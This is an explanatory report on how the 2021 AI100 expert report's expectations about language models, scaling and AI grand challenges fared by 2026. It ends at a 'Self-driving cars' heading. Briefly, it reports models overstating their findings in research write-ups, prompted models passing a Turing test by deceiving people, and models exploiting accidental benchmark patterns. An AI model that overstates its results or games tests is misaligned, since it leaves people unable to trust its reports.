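# The 2021 AI100 report "Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms" and how its expectations fared

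## What is the 2021 AI100 report, and how was it made?

*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, published in September 2021, is an expert report on the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. It is the second report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that plans to convene a new panel of experts about every five years for at least a century. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the 2021 panel of 17 authors, who answered 14 set questions on matters ranging from technical advances to inequality. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after the report was published, so the report records what a well-informed group thought about AI shortly before most of the public had used a chatbot that could write an essay.

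### AI100 and its first report

AI100 grew out of a smaller study in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought AI experts together with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. They worked in subgroups on near-term developments, long-term possibilities, and legal and ethical concerns, met for three days at Asilomar in California, and wrote a short report. Interest in the report led to a recurring study, based at Stanford and funded by an endowment. It launched in December 2014, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). A Standing Committee runs the project, sets the questions for each report and recruits the chair of each panel.

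The first report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", appeared on 1 September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired its 17-member panel. The panel looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, work, and entertainment. It left out military uses. The press covered the report widely, and teachers used it in AI courses.

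### How the panel worked

In response to feedback on the 2016 report, the Standing Committee decided to involve more people from outside computer science. It called for workshop proposals, received more than 100, and funded two, both held in 2019. "Coding Caring", at Stanford in May, dealt with AI in the care of people in need. "Prediction in Practice", at Cornell Tech in June, dealt with software that predicts human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will turn up in court. Each workshop supplied one question for the report.

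In the summer of 2019 the Standing Committee wrote the panel's instructions, or "charge", drawing on the workshops and on the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field that had begun as part of AI100. The charge included 12 "standing questions", which later panels could answer again. Horvitz reasoned that it takes at least two points to define a line, and that the reports can't be compared if each panel chooses its own topics.

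The panel began work in mid-autumn 2020. Because of COVID-19, its members wrote the whole report remotely, with help from professional writers and detailed comments from the Standing Committee. Their acknowledgements credit Stone, by then chair of the Standing Committee, with negotiating solutions to "not-uncommon differences of opinion". The published text has no minority statements and no count of who held which view, so a cautious sentence may express a belief that all 17 members shared or a compromise between members who expected quite different things. Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2022) also posted the 82-page report on the preprint server arXiv on 27 October 2022.

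Eight of the 17 authors held doctorates in computer science, AI or autonomous systems. The other nine came from sociology, economics, law, political science, psychology, philosophy, information studies and technology policy. Thirteen worked at universities or research institutes. Three worked in industry, at Google, LinkedIn and Sony, and Terah Lyons had been the founding director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that works on responsible practice. Most were based in the United States, with others in Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia. Nobody on the panel worked at OpenAI, whose language model GPT-3 comes up throughout the report. The panel was better suited to studying AI's place in society than to assessing in detail where the leading laboratories were heading.

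### The 14 questions

The table shortens the questions and the panel's summaries of its answers. "SQ" marks a standing question and "WQ" a workshop question. In SQ3, a grand challenge is a hard goal that a research field sets itself to drive progress.

| | Question | The panel's answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| SQ1 | Which pictures reflect important progress? | Pictures throughout the report serve as the answer. |
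| SQ2 | What are the most important advances? | Machine learning has moved from the laboratory into everyday products; fully autonomous driving has fallen short of predictions. |
| SQ3 | What are the most inspiring grand challenges? | Above all, machines that work smoothly with people and respect human values. |
| SQ4 | How far do we understand human intelligence? | Researchers increasingly see it as a property of groups; consciousness remains largely mysterious. |
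| SQ5 | What are the prospects for more general AI? | It is still far off, despite progress in learning without human labels and across tasks. |
| SQ6 | How has public sentiment changed? | Awareness has grown, though media coverage exaggerates both promise and threat. |
| SQ7 | What should governments do? | Make regulation more responsive; over 60 countries have AI initiatives, but few regulate AI specifically. |
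| SQ8 | What are the roles of academia and industry? | Industry leads in investment and attracts academics; research on social effects needs both. |
| SQ9 | What are the best opportunities? | Systems that complement people, and automation of dull or dangerous tasks. |
| SQ10 | What are the most pressing dangers? | Faith in AI as a cure-all, biased decisions that look neutral, disinformation, and harm in medicine. |
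| SQ11 | How has AI affected the economy and inequality? | Very little so far, but weak policy could let later gains go to a few. |
| SQ12 | Does "building in how we think" work in the long run? | Progress will probably need both general methods and hand-designed parts. |
| WQ1 | How should public bodies use AI predictions? | By fitting them to local institutions and needs, with the people affected involved. |
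| WQ2 | What can AI do in physical and emotional care? | It can support caring relationships and should not replace them. |

### Where the field stood in 2021

Most of the advances on the panel's list came from machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by working through examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. These networks consist of simple numerical units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. In training, a computer compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples.

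In supervised learning, people have to provide the right answers, for instance by labelling thousands of photographs. Self-supervised learning needs no such labels. The computer hides part of the data, the network guesses what is missing, and the hidden part serves as the answer. The AI100 panel gave the example of an unfinished sentence, "I really enjoyed reading your...", where "book" is a better guess than "coffee". A network that learns to predict words this way is a language model. Once trained, it can write by adding one likely word after another, which lets it answer questions or hold a conversation.

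The transformer, a network design from 2017, made language models much better. It uses "attention" weights to pick out the parts of a text that matter for the word being processed, even when they are far away. The panel's example was the grammar checker in Google Docs, which could flag a wrong word because of another word nine words away. Transformers also worked on images and protein structures, and a single model could handle many different tasks after a little further training (fine-tuning). The panel therefore counted them as a step towards general AI, meaning a system with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence.

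Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters. The panel noted that performance appeared to follow a power law. In its simplest form, the error of a model with N parameters is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where α is a small positive constant. Each tenfold increase in size then multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−α), so the error keeps falling, but each further reduction by that factor requires adding far more parameters than the last.

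OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the previous largest model, released three months earlier, and cost millions of dollars to build. GPT-3 could produce news stories, poems and computer code, and the panel reprinted its fluent product description of a nonexistent and probably impossible toy. But it made mistakes, especially in long passages and in conversation, and the panel described such text generation as "currently not reliable or accurate". In 2021 ordinary people used language models mainly through other products, such as translation, web search and writing aids.

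### What kind of forecast the report contains

Few of the 14 questions are directly about the future. The panel remarked that the 2016 study was about life in 2030, while much of its own report was about life in 2021. Statements about the future still appear throughout the text, and some are much easier to check than others.

A handful of the challenges have dates or exact criteria, most of which the panel took from elsewhere. RoboCup, a robot football competition, aims for a team of robots that can beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. The "AI Scientist" challenge aims for systems that make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also by 2050, a goal that panel member Hiroaki Kitano had set out in 2016. Another challenge has no date but requires an AI to win gold at the International Math Olympiad under the same time limit as the human contestants, with solutions that a proof-checking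 program can verify in ten minutes. The panel called these goals inspiring but did not say whether or when it expected anyone to reach them, so the dates should not be read as its own forecasts.

The panel's own expectations are vaguer. It expected AI to take over many mundane and potentially dangerous tasks "in the near future". It wrote that the recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end", and that the most progress over the next decade may come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. It also wrote that large-scale economic disruption from AI would "likely take many years, if it happens at all". Of these, only the neurosymbolic forecast has a deadline.

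Some of the panel's descriptions of the present also imply predictions. The panel said that language models did not deeply understand the texts they processed, and that this was "fundamentally limiting their utility" in many sensitive applications. If the limit is fundamental, more data and computing power should not remove it. The panel also reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, and called this rate of growth "unsupportable". A reader in 2021 would reasonably have taken that as a prediction that growth would slow, though the panel did not say when.

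The panel attached no probabilities to its expectations, so we can't score them in the usual way. The standard measure for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose the dominance of deep learning, which the panel said "may" end, did not end. The panel's score would be 0.09 if "may" meant 30% and 0.36 if it meant 60%. We also can't test the panel's calibration, meaning whether the things it called likely came about more often than the things it called possible, and by how much. A fair assessment can only consider whether events went in the direction the panel indicated, roughly how fast, and whether its reasons held up.

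### How the panel marked its predecessor

The panel's charge also included looking back at the 2016 report and noting what had changed. Its members did this in annotations, which fill the last pages of the 2021 report. AI100 also attached the annotations to the online text of the 2016 report. Julie Shah, an MIT roboticist who had also served on the 2016 panel, led the work.

The annotators wrote that the transport chapter's prediction about self-driving cars, which gave the date 2020, was "overly optimistic, in retrospect". The 2016 panel had expected a sudden transition, but the annotators expected a gradual one, more like the switch to flat-screen televisions than the rush to smartphones. They also cited the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks, who had predicted that driverless taxi services would reach 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028. Simpler technology had done better, with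 blind-spot warning systems available in 30% of new cars in 2016 and in 90% by 2021.

The annotators judged the earlier worries about widespread job disruption premature, although still worth attention. They thought the 2016 panel had been too hopeful about social harms. That panel had treated bias as something developers could address with well-deployed tools, whereas the 2021 panel held that technical fixes could solve only part of the problem. Some 2016 passages, including one in which parking problems become obsolete, looked to the annotators like "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology is a cure-all.

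The 2021 report assesses the 2016 report in prose comments, without a scale or a count of hits and misses. Its comments on cars and jobs both say that change had come more slowly than the 2016 report suggested. That was a sound reading of the five years to 2021, and it may well have made the panel more cautious about the next five.

### The 2026 report

AI100 published its third report, "AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI", on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the new panel answered the 12 standing questions again and compared developments since 2021 with the earlier panel's assessments. It also listed 12 main findings, the first being that the chief advances in generative AI came from scaling. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, according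 to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. One member, the computer scientist Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, had also co-written the 2021 report, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

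## What did the panel expect of language models and general AI, and what happened?

The panel expected transformers to help make AI more general, and they did. It also thought scaling was running into limits that would push researchers back towards hand-designed components and explicit logic. That expectation fared badly, because over the next five years scaled-up neural networks became useful for far more than the panel had anticipated, and the limits it named began to matter only after models had grown enormously.

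### What the panel thought general AI needed

In its answer on general AI (SQ5), the AI100 panel classed every leading application of 2021 as narrow, meaning good at a specific task. Its main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five in 2016. Later versions in the same line of research learned without human games, and eventually without being given the rules. Although DeepMind's method was general, what each program learned was still specific to the game.

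The panel saw progress on three abilities that a general system would need: learning without human labels, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and carrying knowledge from one task to another. Its best example of learning without labels was transformers, which it called "a promising tool for creating more general AI systems". In its answer on opportunities, written before ChatGPT, the panel correctly identified summarisation and interactive chat as having great potential.

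The panel found that AI lacked common sense, which it broke down into background knowledge about the world, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to see analogies. It wrote that AI remained very far from human abilities in all of these and "perhaps will never gain common sense or general intelligence" without closer contact with the physical world. The short summary at the front contains the milder claim that AI will "likely remain very far" from human abilities without such contact. It's not clear which claim the panel as a whole believed.

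### Why it doubted that scaling would be enough

The panel based its doubts on what language models could and couldn't do in 2021. Some had reached superhuman scores on question-answering tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the test questions, but they were still well below human level on questions that came up naturally.

The AI100 panel also worried about cause and effect. A network trained to predict text learns which words go together, but the panel thought it had very little ability to predict what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened under different conditions. The panel expected that systems "significantly more powerful" than those of 2021 would need to understand causes, but left open whether they could learn this from text alone. It also thought robust generalisation would probably require learning from a few examples and adding symbolic reasoning,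 in which a program applies logical rules to explicit facts.

SQ12 connects these doubts to an old debate. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), argued in a blog post that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Champion chess and Go programs, for instance, contained no hand-written strategies for those games. Rodney Brooks replied that every notable success had also taken a great deal of human ingenuity. In the panel's account, the general problem-solvers of the 1960s and 1970s gave way to hand-coded expert systems in the 1980s, and deep learning brought general methods back in the 2010s. The panel thought the field was starting to move away from general methods again, for six reasons.

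| Limit | The panel's argument in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Computation | Chip performance no longer doubles every two years, because of quantum effects and development costs. |
| Model size | The computation used in the largest training runs cannot keep doubling every three and a half months. |
| Sustainability | Large models use a lot of energy, although data centres are becoming more efficient. |
| Data | Many problems offer few examples. Surgeons have performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants. |
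| Brittleness | Changing a single pixel can make a vision system label a bus as a banana. |
| Semantics | Google Translate can translate "the keyboard is dead" without any grasp of why the metaphor works. |

The summary of SQ12 is blunter than the full answer. Both include the statement that deep learning's dominance may be coming to an end, but in the full answer the panel also calls either extreme "a straw man". It recommends combining general methods with hand-coded ones, along with faster processors and more data. Its main example was Dr. Fill, a program that won the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament by combining deep learning, older AI techniques and specific knowledge of crosswords.

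The full text also gives the choice of network design, such as using transformers for language, as an example of human insight. If choosing a transformer counts as "building in how we think", nearly any successful system will confirm the broad thesis, which makes it almost impossible to refute. The expectation worth testing is the narrower one, that progress would come from specialised components and symbolic methods.

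### What a scaling law promises

The panel accepted that performance followed a power law, and cited two papers for it. One was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They measured a model's loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. When neither data nor computing power limited the model, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters.

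Making a model ten times larger therefore multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct next word. At 10 billion parameters the loss would be 1.68 and the probability 19%, and at 100 billion they would be 1.41 and 24%. Halving the original loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

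One can accept all of this and still doubt that scaling leads to general AI. The improvements are expensive. The law also describes how well a model predicts text similar to its training data, whereas the panel was mainly interested in how well a system copes with a new kind of task. And nobody could use the formula to work out a model's abilities from its loss, such as whether a model with a loss of 1.41 would be able to debug a program or explain a joke.

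So the panel's position was coherent, but it gave too little weight to what else a model might learn as it got better at predicting text. The training text includes computer code, textbooks, arguments and instructions, and a network can't keep getting better at predicting all of these without picking up much of what they are about. There was already a hint of this in GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced it, reported that the model could often pick up a new task from a handful of examples placed in its input, with no further training. The panel listed learning from small samples as something that greater generality would probably require, but did not mention this result in that passage.

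### From GPT-3 to agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using a descendant of GPT-3 that it had trained further on human feedback. People ranked sample answers, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. The panel had singled out conversation as a setting where GPT-3 often went wrong, and this training made the model much better at it.

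GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It scored 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics, up from GPT-3's 44%. The panel had cited the MMLU paper in a footnote as evidence that GPT-3 could answer many questions reasonably well "and some not at all".

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Its results improved with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. This gave developers a second way to improve answers by using more computing power, besides building a larger model.

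As the panel pointed out, test scores are imperfect evidence of understanding. The tests also have faults. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites a review that found invalid questions in several popular benchmarks, from 2% of those in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete is harder to dismiss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this length as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR tested models mainly on software tasks. The recent models worked as agents that could run programs and act on the results. The horizon was a few seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about an hour for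 the best model of March 2025. Over those six years it doubled about every seven months.

Models that kept taking on longer jobs at this rate had not hit a fundamental limit on their usefulness. The panel claimed such a limit only for "many sensitive applications", where rare mistakes can do serious harm, and its worry about reliability there is still partly justified. People still disagree about whether language models understand anything, and the panel offered no test for "deep understanding", so that part of its claim is hard to judge. But the panel expected the lack of understanding to limit what the models could be used for, and that did not happen, at least in software.

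Deep learning also remained dominant. The leading systems of 2026 are deep neural networks, and most language models are still based on transformers. Constantin reports that Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, said general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" since 2021. The 2021 panel's description of all leading applications as narrow was out of date within about two years.

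The panel's remark about "unsupportable" growth in computation held up better, if we read it literally. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, nearly 70 times as many. The two models came out 34 months apart, so computation doubled every five to six months. Had it kept doubling every three and a half months, it would have grown more than 800-fold. Growth did slow, as the panel implied it would, but the increase was still enough to transform the technology.

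### Image generation

The panel called generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading technique for generating images, "a major breakthrough", but other techniques were about to overtake them. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. By 2021 GANs could produce convincing portraits of people who did not exist, with occasional errors such as the missing shoulder in the portrait the panel reprinted.

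To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict the noise, so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a written description. Training is more stable than with a GAN, in which either network can become too strong for the other to keep learning, and the results are more varied. OpenAI researchers published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* in May 2021, four months before the panel's report. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion, both diffusion models, brought image generation to a mass audience in 2022.

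The panel's discussion of image processing covers GANs but leaves out diffusion. Its caption to some pictures from the first DALL-E describes combining GANs with transformers, which is misleading because DALL-E generated images with a transformer, not a GAN. These slips are understandable, since a technique could go from a research paper to a consumer product in a year. The panel's broader point that transformers would work on many kinds of data held up better than its choice of image technique.

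### Are the limits of 2026 the ones the panel meant?

The 2026 panel's first finding, in the list Smith reproduces, is that scaling drove the main advances in generative AI over five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints". According to Constantin, the panel pointed to a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing power for the most advanced models. These limits sound a lot like those in SQ12, and the computing power problem is basically the same, but at a far larger scale.

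The two panels' concerns about data were less alike. The 2021 panel was mostly concerned with problems that have few examples, such as rare operations, while the 2026 panel described developers who had already used much of the good data that exists. The 2021 panel also listed energy as a limit, but largely reassured readers by noting that offsetting the carbon dioxide from training GPT-3 would cost only a few thousand dollars. The 2026 panel found that investment in data centres and chips was straining supplies of energy and fresh water.

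Models are still brittle, especially in vision. Stanford HAI reported in April 2026 that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

The panel thought that general intelligence itself might depend on contact with the physical world. Instead, models became very general in work done through text and code, while remaining less reliable at visual tasks. That weakness could still lend the panel's remark some support, since a system that has never handled objects may well be worse at seeing them.

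A better defence is that developers have added tools to text prediction. An agent in 2026 can search the web, run programs, or submit a proof to a proof-checker. Programs and proof-checkers apply explicit rules to symbols, so one could reasonably call the whole system neurosymbolic. The panel also deserves credit for discussing reinforcement learning at length as a route to more general systems.

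Even so, this is very different from the hand-coding the panel had in mind in SQ12. Engineers supply general tools without first writing down the rules of each subject, and the network writes the programs and determines when to run them. Sutton's 2019 post named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows, and reasoning models rely heavily on both. The panel was right that plain text prediction would need supplementing, but most of the supplements were the kind of general methods Sutton favored.

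The 2026 panel likewise expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Constraints on scaling haven't yet slowed progress. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) concluded that AI capability "is not plateauing". The forecast that neurosymbolic AI may make the most progress runs until 2031. If it comes true, it will probably be through neural networks that use symbolic tools, which are neurosymbolic only in a loose sense.

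### Two forecasts from August 2021

The last finding Smith lists from the 2026 panel is that "few people predicted where AI would be today, even five years ago". Two forecasts from August 2021, a month before the AI100 report came out, help show how much anyone could have foreseen.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, and the best model at the time scored about 7% on it. Steinhardt published the first results in 2022.

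| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |

The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, expecting a score of around 50% only by 2025. They were not simply pessimists, since Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that they expected even that much. They also overestimated progress on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images, which fits the AI100 panel's complaint about brittleness.

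In a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, imagined the next five years, one year at a time. He described companies fine-tuning huge transformers trained on both text and images, chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, a wave of hype and investment, and AI assistants maturing by 2026. Much of this happened, some of it earlier than he predicted. He was less accurate about politics, where he expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories. This has not happened to anything like the extent he described.

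The contest is stronger evidence of what informed people expected, because the forecasters gave numbers in advance and Steinhardt reported the misses along with the rest. Kokotajlo's post is famous partly because it turned out well, and plenty of other scenarios from 2021 are forgotten. Still, it shows that a careful reader of public research could get the picture roughly right by assuming that scaling would continue to work. The AI100 panel had read some of the same research, so it could have described continued rapid progress as a serious possibility, alongside the return to hand-designed methods that it expected.

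## Which of the goals it named have been reached?

AI reached the panel's mathematical goals quickly and then went far beyond them. It also passed the usual version of the Turing test, though not the version the panel preferred. Driverless taxis now carry large numbers of passengers in some cities, but robots are far from beating the world's best footballers. The goal the panel cared about most, machines that work well with people and follow their values, is still open.

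Most of these goals come from *What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, the AI100 panel's answer to SQ3, which starts from a list that the AI pioneer Raj Reddy drew up in 1988. The panel counted four of Reddy's challenges as fully or largely solved: a program that answers questions after reading a textbook, a champion chess machine, a car that avoids accidents and a telephone that translates. The two it listed as open were mathematical discovery and a small set of machine tools that could make more tools from local raw materials. Nobody has built such a set yet.

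### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The panel's goal was an AI that could win a gold medal, on terms it took from the IMO Grand Challenge, a project that researchers launched in 2019. The project's own rules were demanding:

- The AI receives each problem in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step, and must answer in Lean too.
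- Lean's checking program must be able to verify each proof within ten minutes. An incomplete proof earns nothing.
- The AI has the same time as the contestants, but can use as much computing power as it likes.
- Its developers must release it as open source before the contest, and it can't use the internet.
- Its score must be high enough for gold that year.

The panel kept the challenge's time limit, checkable proofs and gold-medal score, but left out its other conditions. The challenge's founders had assumed that people would trust a long proof from an AI only if a computer could check it. That assumption looked doubtful by early 2023, as language models got better at writing mathematics in ordinary prose.

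Google DeepMind (2024) was the first to come close. Its AlphaProof system searched for proofs in Lean and used reinforcement learning to learn from the ones that worked, while a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the solutions 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and one problem took the system three days. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the result to Lean users, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending that long on one problem. He pointed out that the students would also have done much better with three days.

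A year later two companies reached gold with models that worked in natural language instead. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that an experimental reasoning model had read the official problems and written its proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Former medallists graded its proofs. An advanced version of Google's Gemini got the same score, graded by the IMO's own graders.

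| System | Score | Machine-checkable proofs? | Within contestants' time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 of 42, silver | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 35 of 42, gold | No | Yes |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 of 42, gold | No | Yes |
| Seed Prover, 2025 | 30 of 42, silver | Yes | No |

Seed Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came close with formal proofs. According to *Seed Prover Announcement*, it had complete proofs of four problems and two points for a partial answer to another when the IMO certified its score. The team completed a fifth proof after the competition. Harmonic, an American start-up, also announced Lean proofs of five problems that July, but it's unclear whether its system kept to the contestants' time limits, and Harmonic had not released it beforehand. So no system met the full rules in 2024 or 2025. The models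 that earned gold in 2025 faced easier terms in one respect, since human graders read their proofs, but unlike AlphaProof, they had to work from the problems as written.

By the autumn of 2026 this distinction mattered much less. AI could produce checkable proofs for problems far harder than any in the olympiad, so the best systems could almost certainly meet the panel's terms, whether or not one had done so in a contest.

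Mathematical discovery was the more ambitious goal. In a note, AI100 described the missing ability as generating "a novel interesting mathematical conjecture and proving it in a way humans understand". On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. It says, roughly, that although a spreading wave can pile up into a high peak at one moment, such peaks are too brief to matter much if we average over time as well as space. It implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof within a day and published both versions on 26 October, as it explained in *Working with academic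 communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., and it states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where s has real part 1/2. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread, so the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most about √x · log x.

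The panel's goal of mathematical discovery has been reached for proofs but is less settled for conjectures. The panel's note also requires AI to pick out interesting new questions for itself. The two proofs don't show that it can, because people posed both problems, one of them 167 years ago.

### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's original game of 1950, an interrogator exchanged written messages with a woman and a machine pretending to be a woman. The machine passed if it did as well as a man would. Today people usually mean a simpler test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The panel thought GPT-3 could not, partly because it made mistakes in conversation and partly because chatbots made hateful remarks in situations where any socially competent person would know not to.

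AI100 also doubted that passing the Turing test was a good goal. Google had caused an outcry in 2018 with Duplex, a telephone assistant that said "umm" and "ahh" while booking appointments and seemed designed to fool people. The panel suggested a different test, in which a machine should converse fluently while the other person still realises it is a machine. It borrowed part of the idea from Barbara Grosz, an AI researcher who in 2012 had proposed judging a computer as a member of a team. The computer should act intelligently enough, over a long period and in changing conditions, that its teammates are not baffled by it and don't keep noticing that it isn't human.

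Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the best-known test of the usual version in 2025. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. The 284 participants were students and paid online volunteers. An AI that nobody could tell from a person would be chosen half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was chosen 73% of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 56%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23%.

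Those high scores depended on telling the models to play a rather introverted young person who used slang. Without this character, GPT-4.5 scored only 36%. This qualifies the result only a little, since such a prompt is easy to write. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models also passed in 15-minute conversations, and quotes Jones as saying that people should be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. The length of the conversation may still matter. When another group set no time limit and followed Turing's instructions more closely, all but one of its participants spotted the machine, although that machine was the older GPT-4 Turbo.

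So AI passed the familiar short test in 2025, less than four years after the panel described GPT-3's failings. That result doesn't show whether AI can pass the panel's own version, because the models succeeded by deceiving people. Ordinary assistants provide better evidence. Branding in Asia's *Internet Users Top 6 Billion* (2025) reports that more than a billion people were using standalone AI tools every month by October 2025. Most of them presumably knew they were talking to a machine and found it fluent anyway. That comes close to what the panel asked for, but Grosz's standard of a long-term teammate is much harder to meet, and an assistant that made one baffling mistake in a month of good work would fail it.

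### The goals set for 2050

The AI Scientist challenge is to build systems that make discoveries, some of them "at the level worthy of the Nobel Prize or other relevant recognition". The systems must also choose research goals, design experiments, notice when they have found something important, and explain it to others.

For this reason, the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry doesn't count. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of it for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins with computers. Hassabis, Jumper and their colleagues decided that protein structure was worth studying, built the system, trained it on structures that other scientists had spent decades working out in the laboratory, and wrote up the results. The prize also isn't a sign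 of progress since the report, because the panel had already praised AlphaFold's 2020 success.

The mathematics of 2026 is a stronger candidate. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely deserves "other relevant recognition". Judged by discovery alone, AI reached the goal 24 years early. But mathematics is a special case because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer.

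Progress in experimental science has been more modest. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI showed that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on their designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, though specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. This fits the AI100 panel's prediction of "significantly more AI-based automation in chemistry and biology" in *What are the most promising opportunities for AI?*, its answer to SQ9. The work is still some way from a system that runs its own research programme.

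Judging whether a result is any good is part of the AI Scientist challenge, and two other results from 2026 show that models are much worse at this than at proving theorems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the better of two models achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

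RoboCup's goal of beating the World Cup champions is further off. The panel noted that the best robots could occasionally score in the yearly match against people, but the human players, mostly researchers, still dominated. Humanoid robots have improved since then. In June 2025, four university teams played three-a-side football in Beijing without human control, although the robots often fell over and a couple had to be carried off on stretchers.

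Football requires quick, reliable movement in surroundings that keep changing, and robots remain poor at this. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that robots succeeded in 89.4% of tasks in a widely used simulation but only 12% of household tasks in real homes. Household tasks differ from football, but a robot that can't cope with an unfamiliar home is unlikely to cope with World Cup opponents. This record doesn't rule out success by 2050, but there is very little sign of it yet.

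### Self-driving cars

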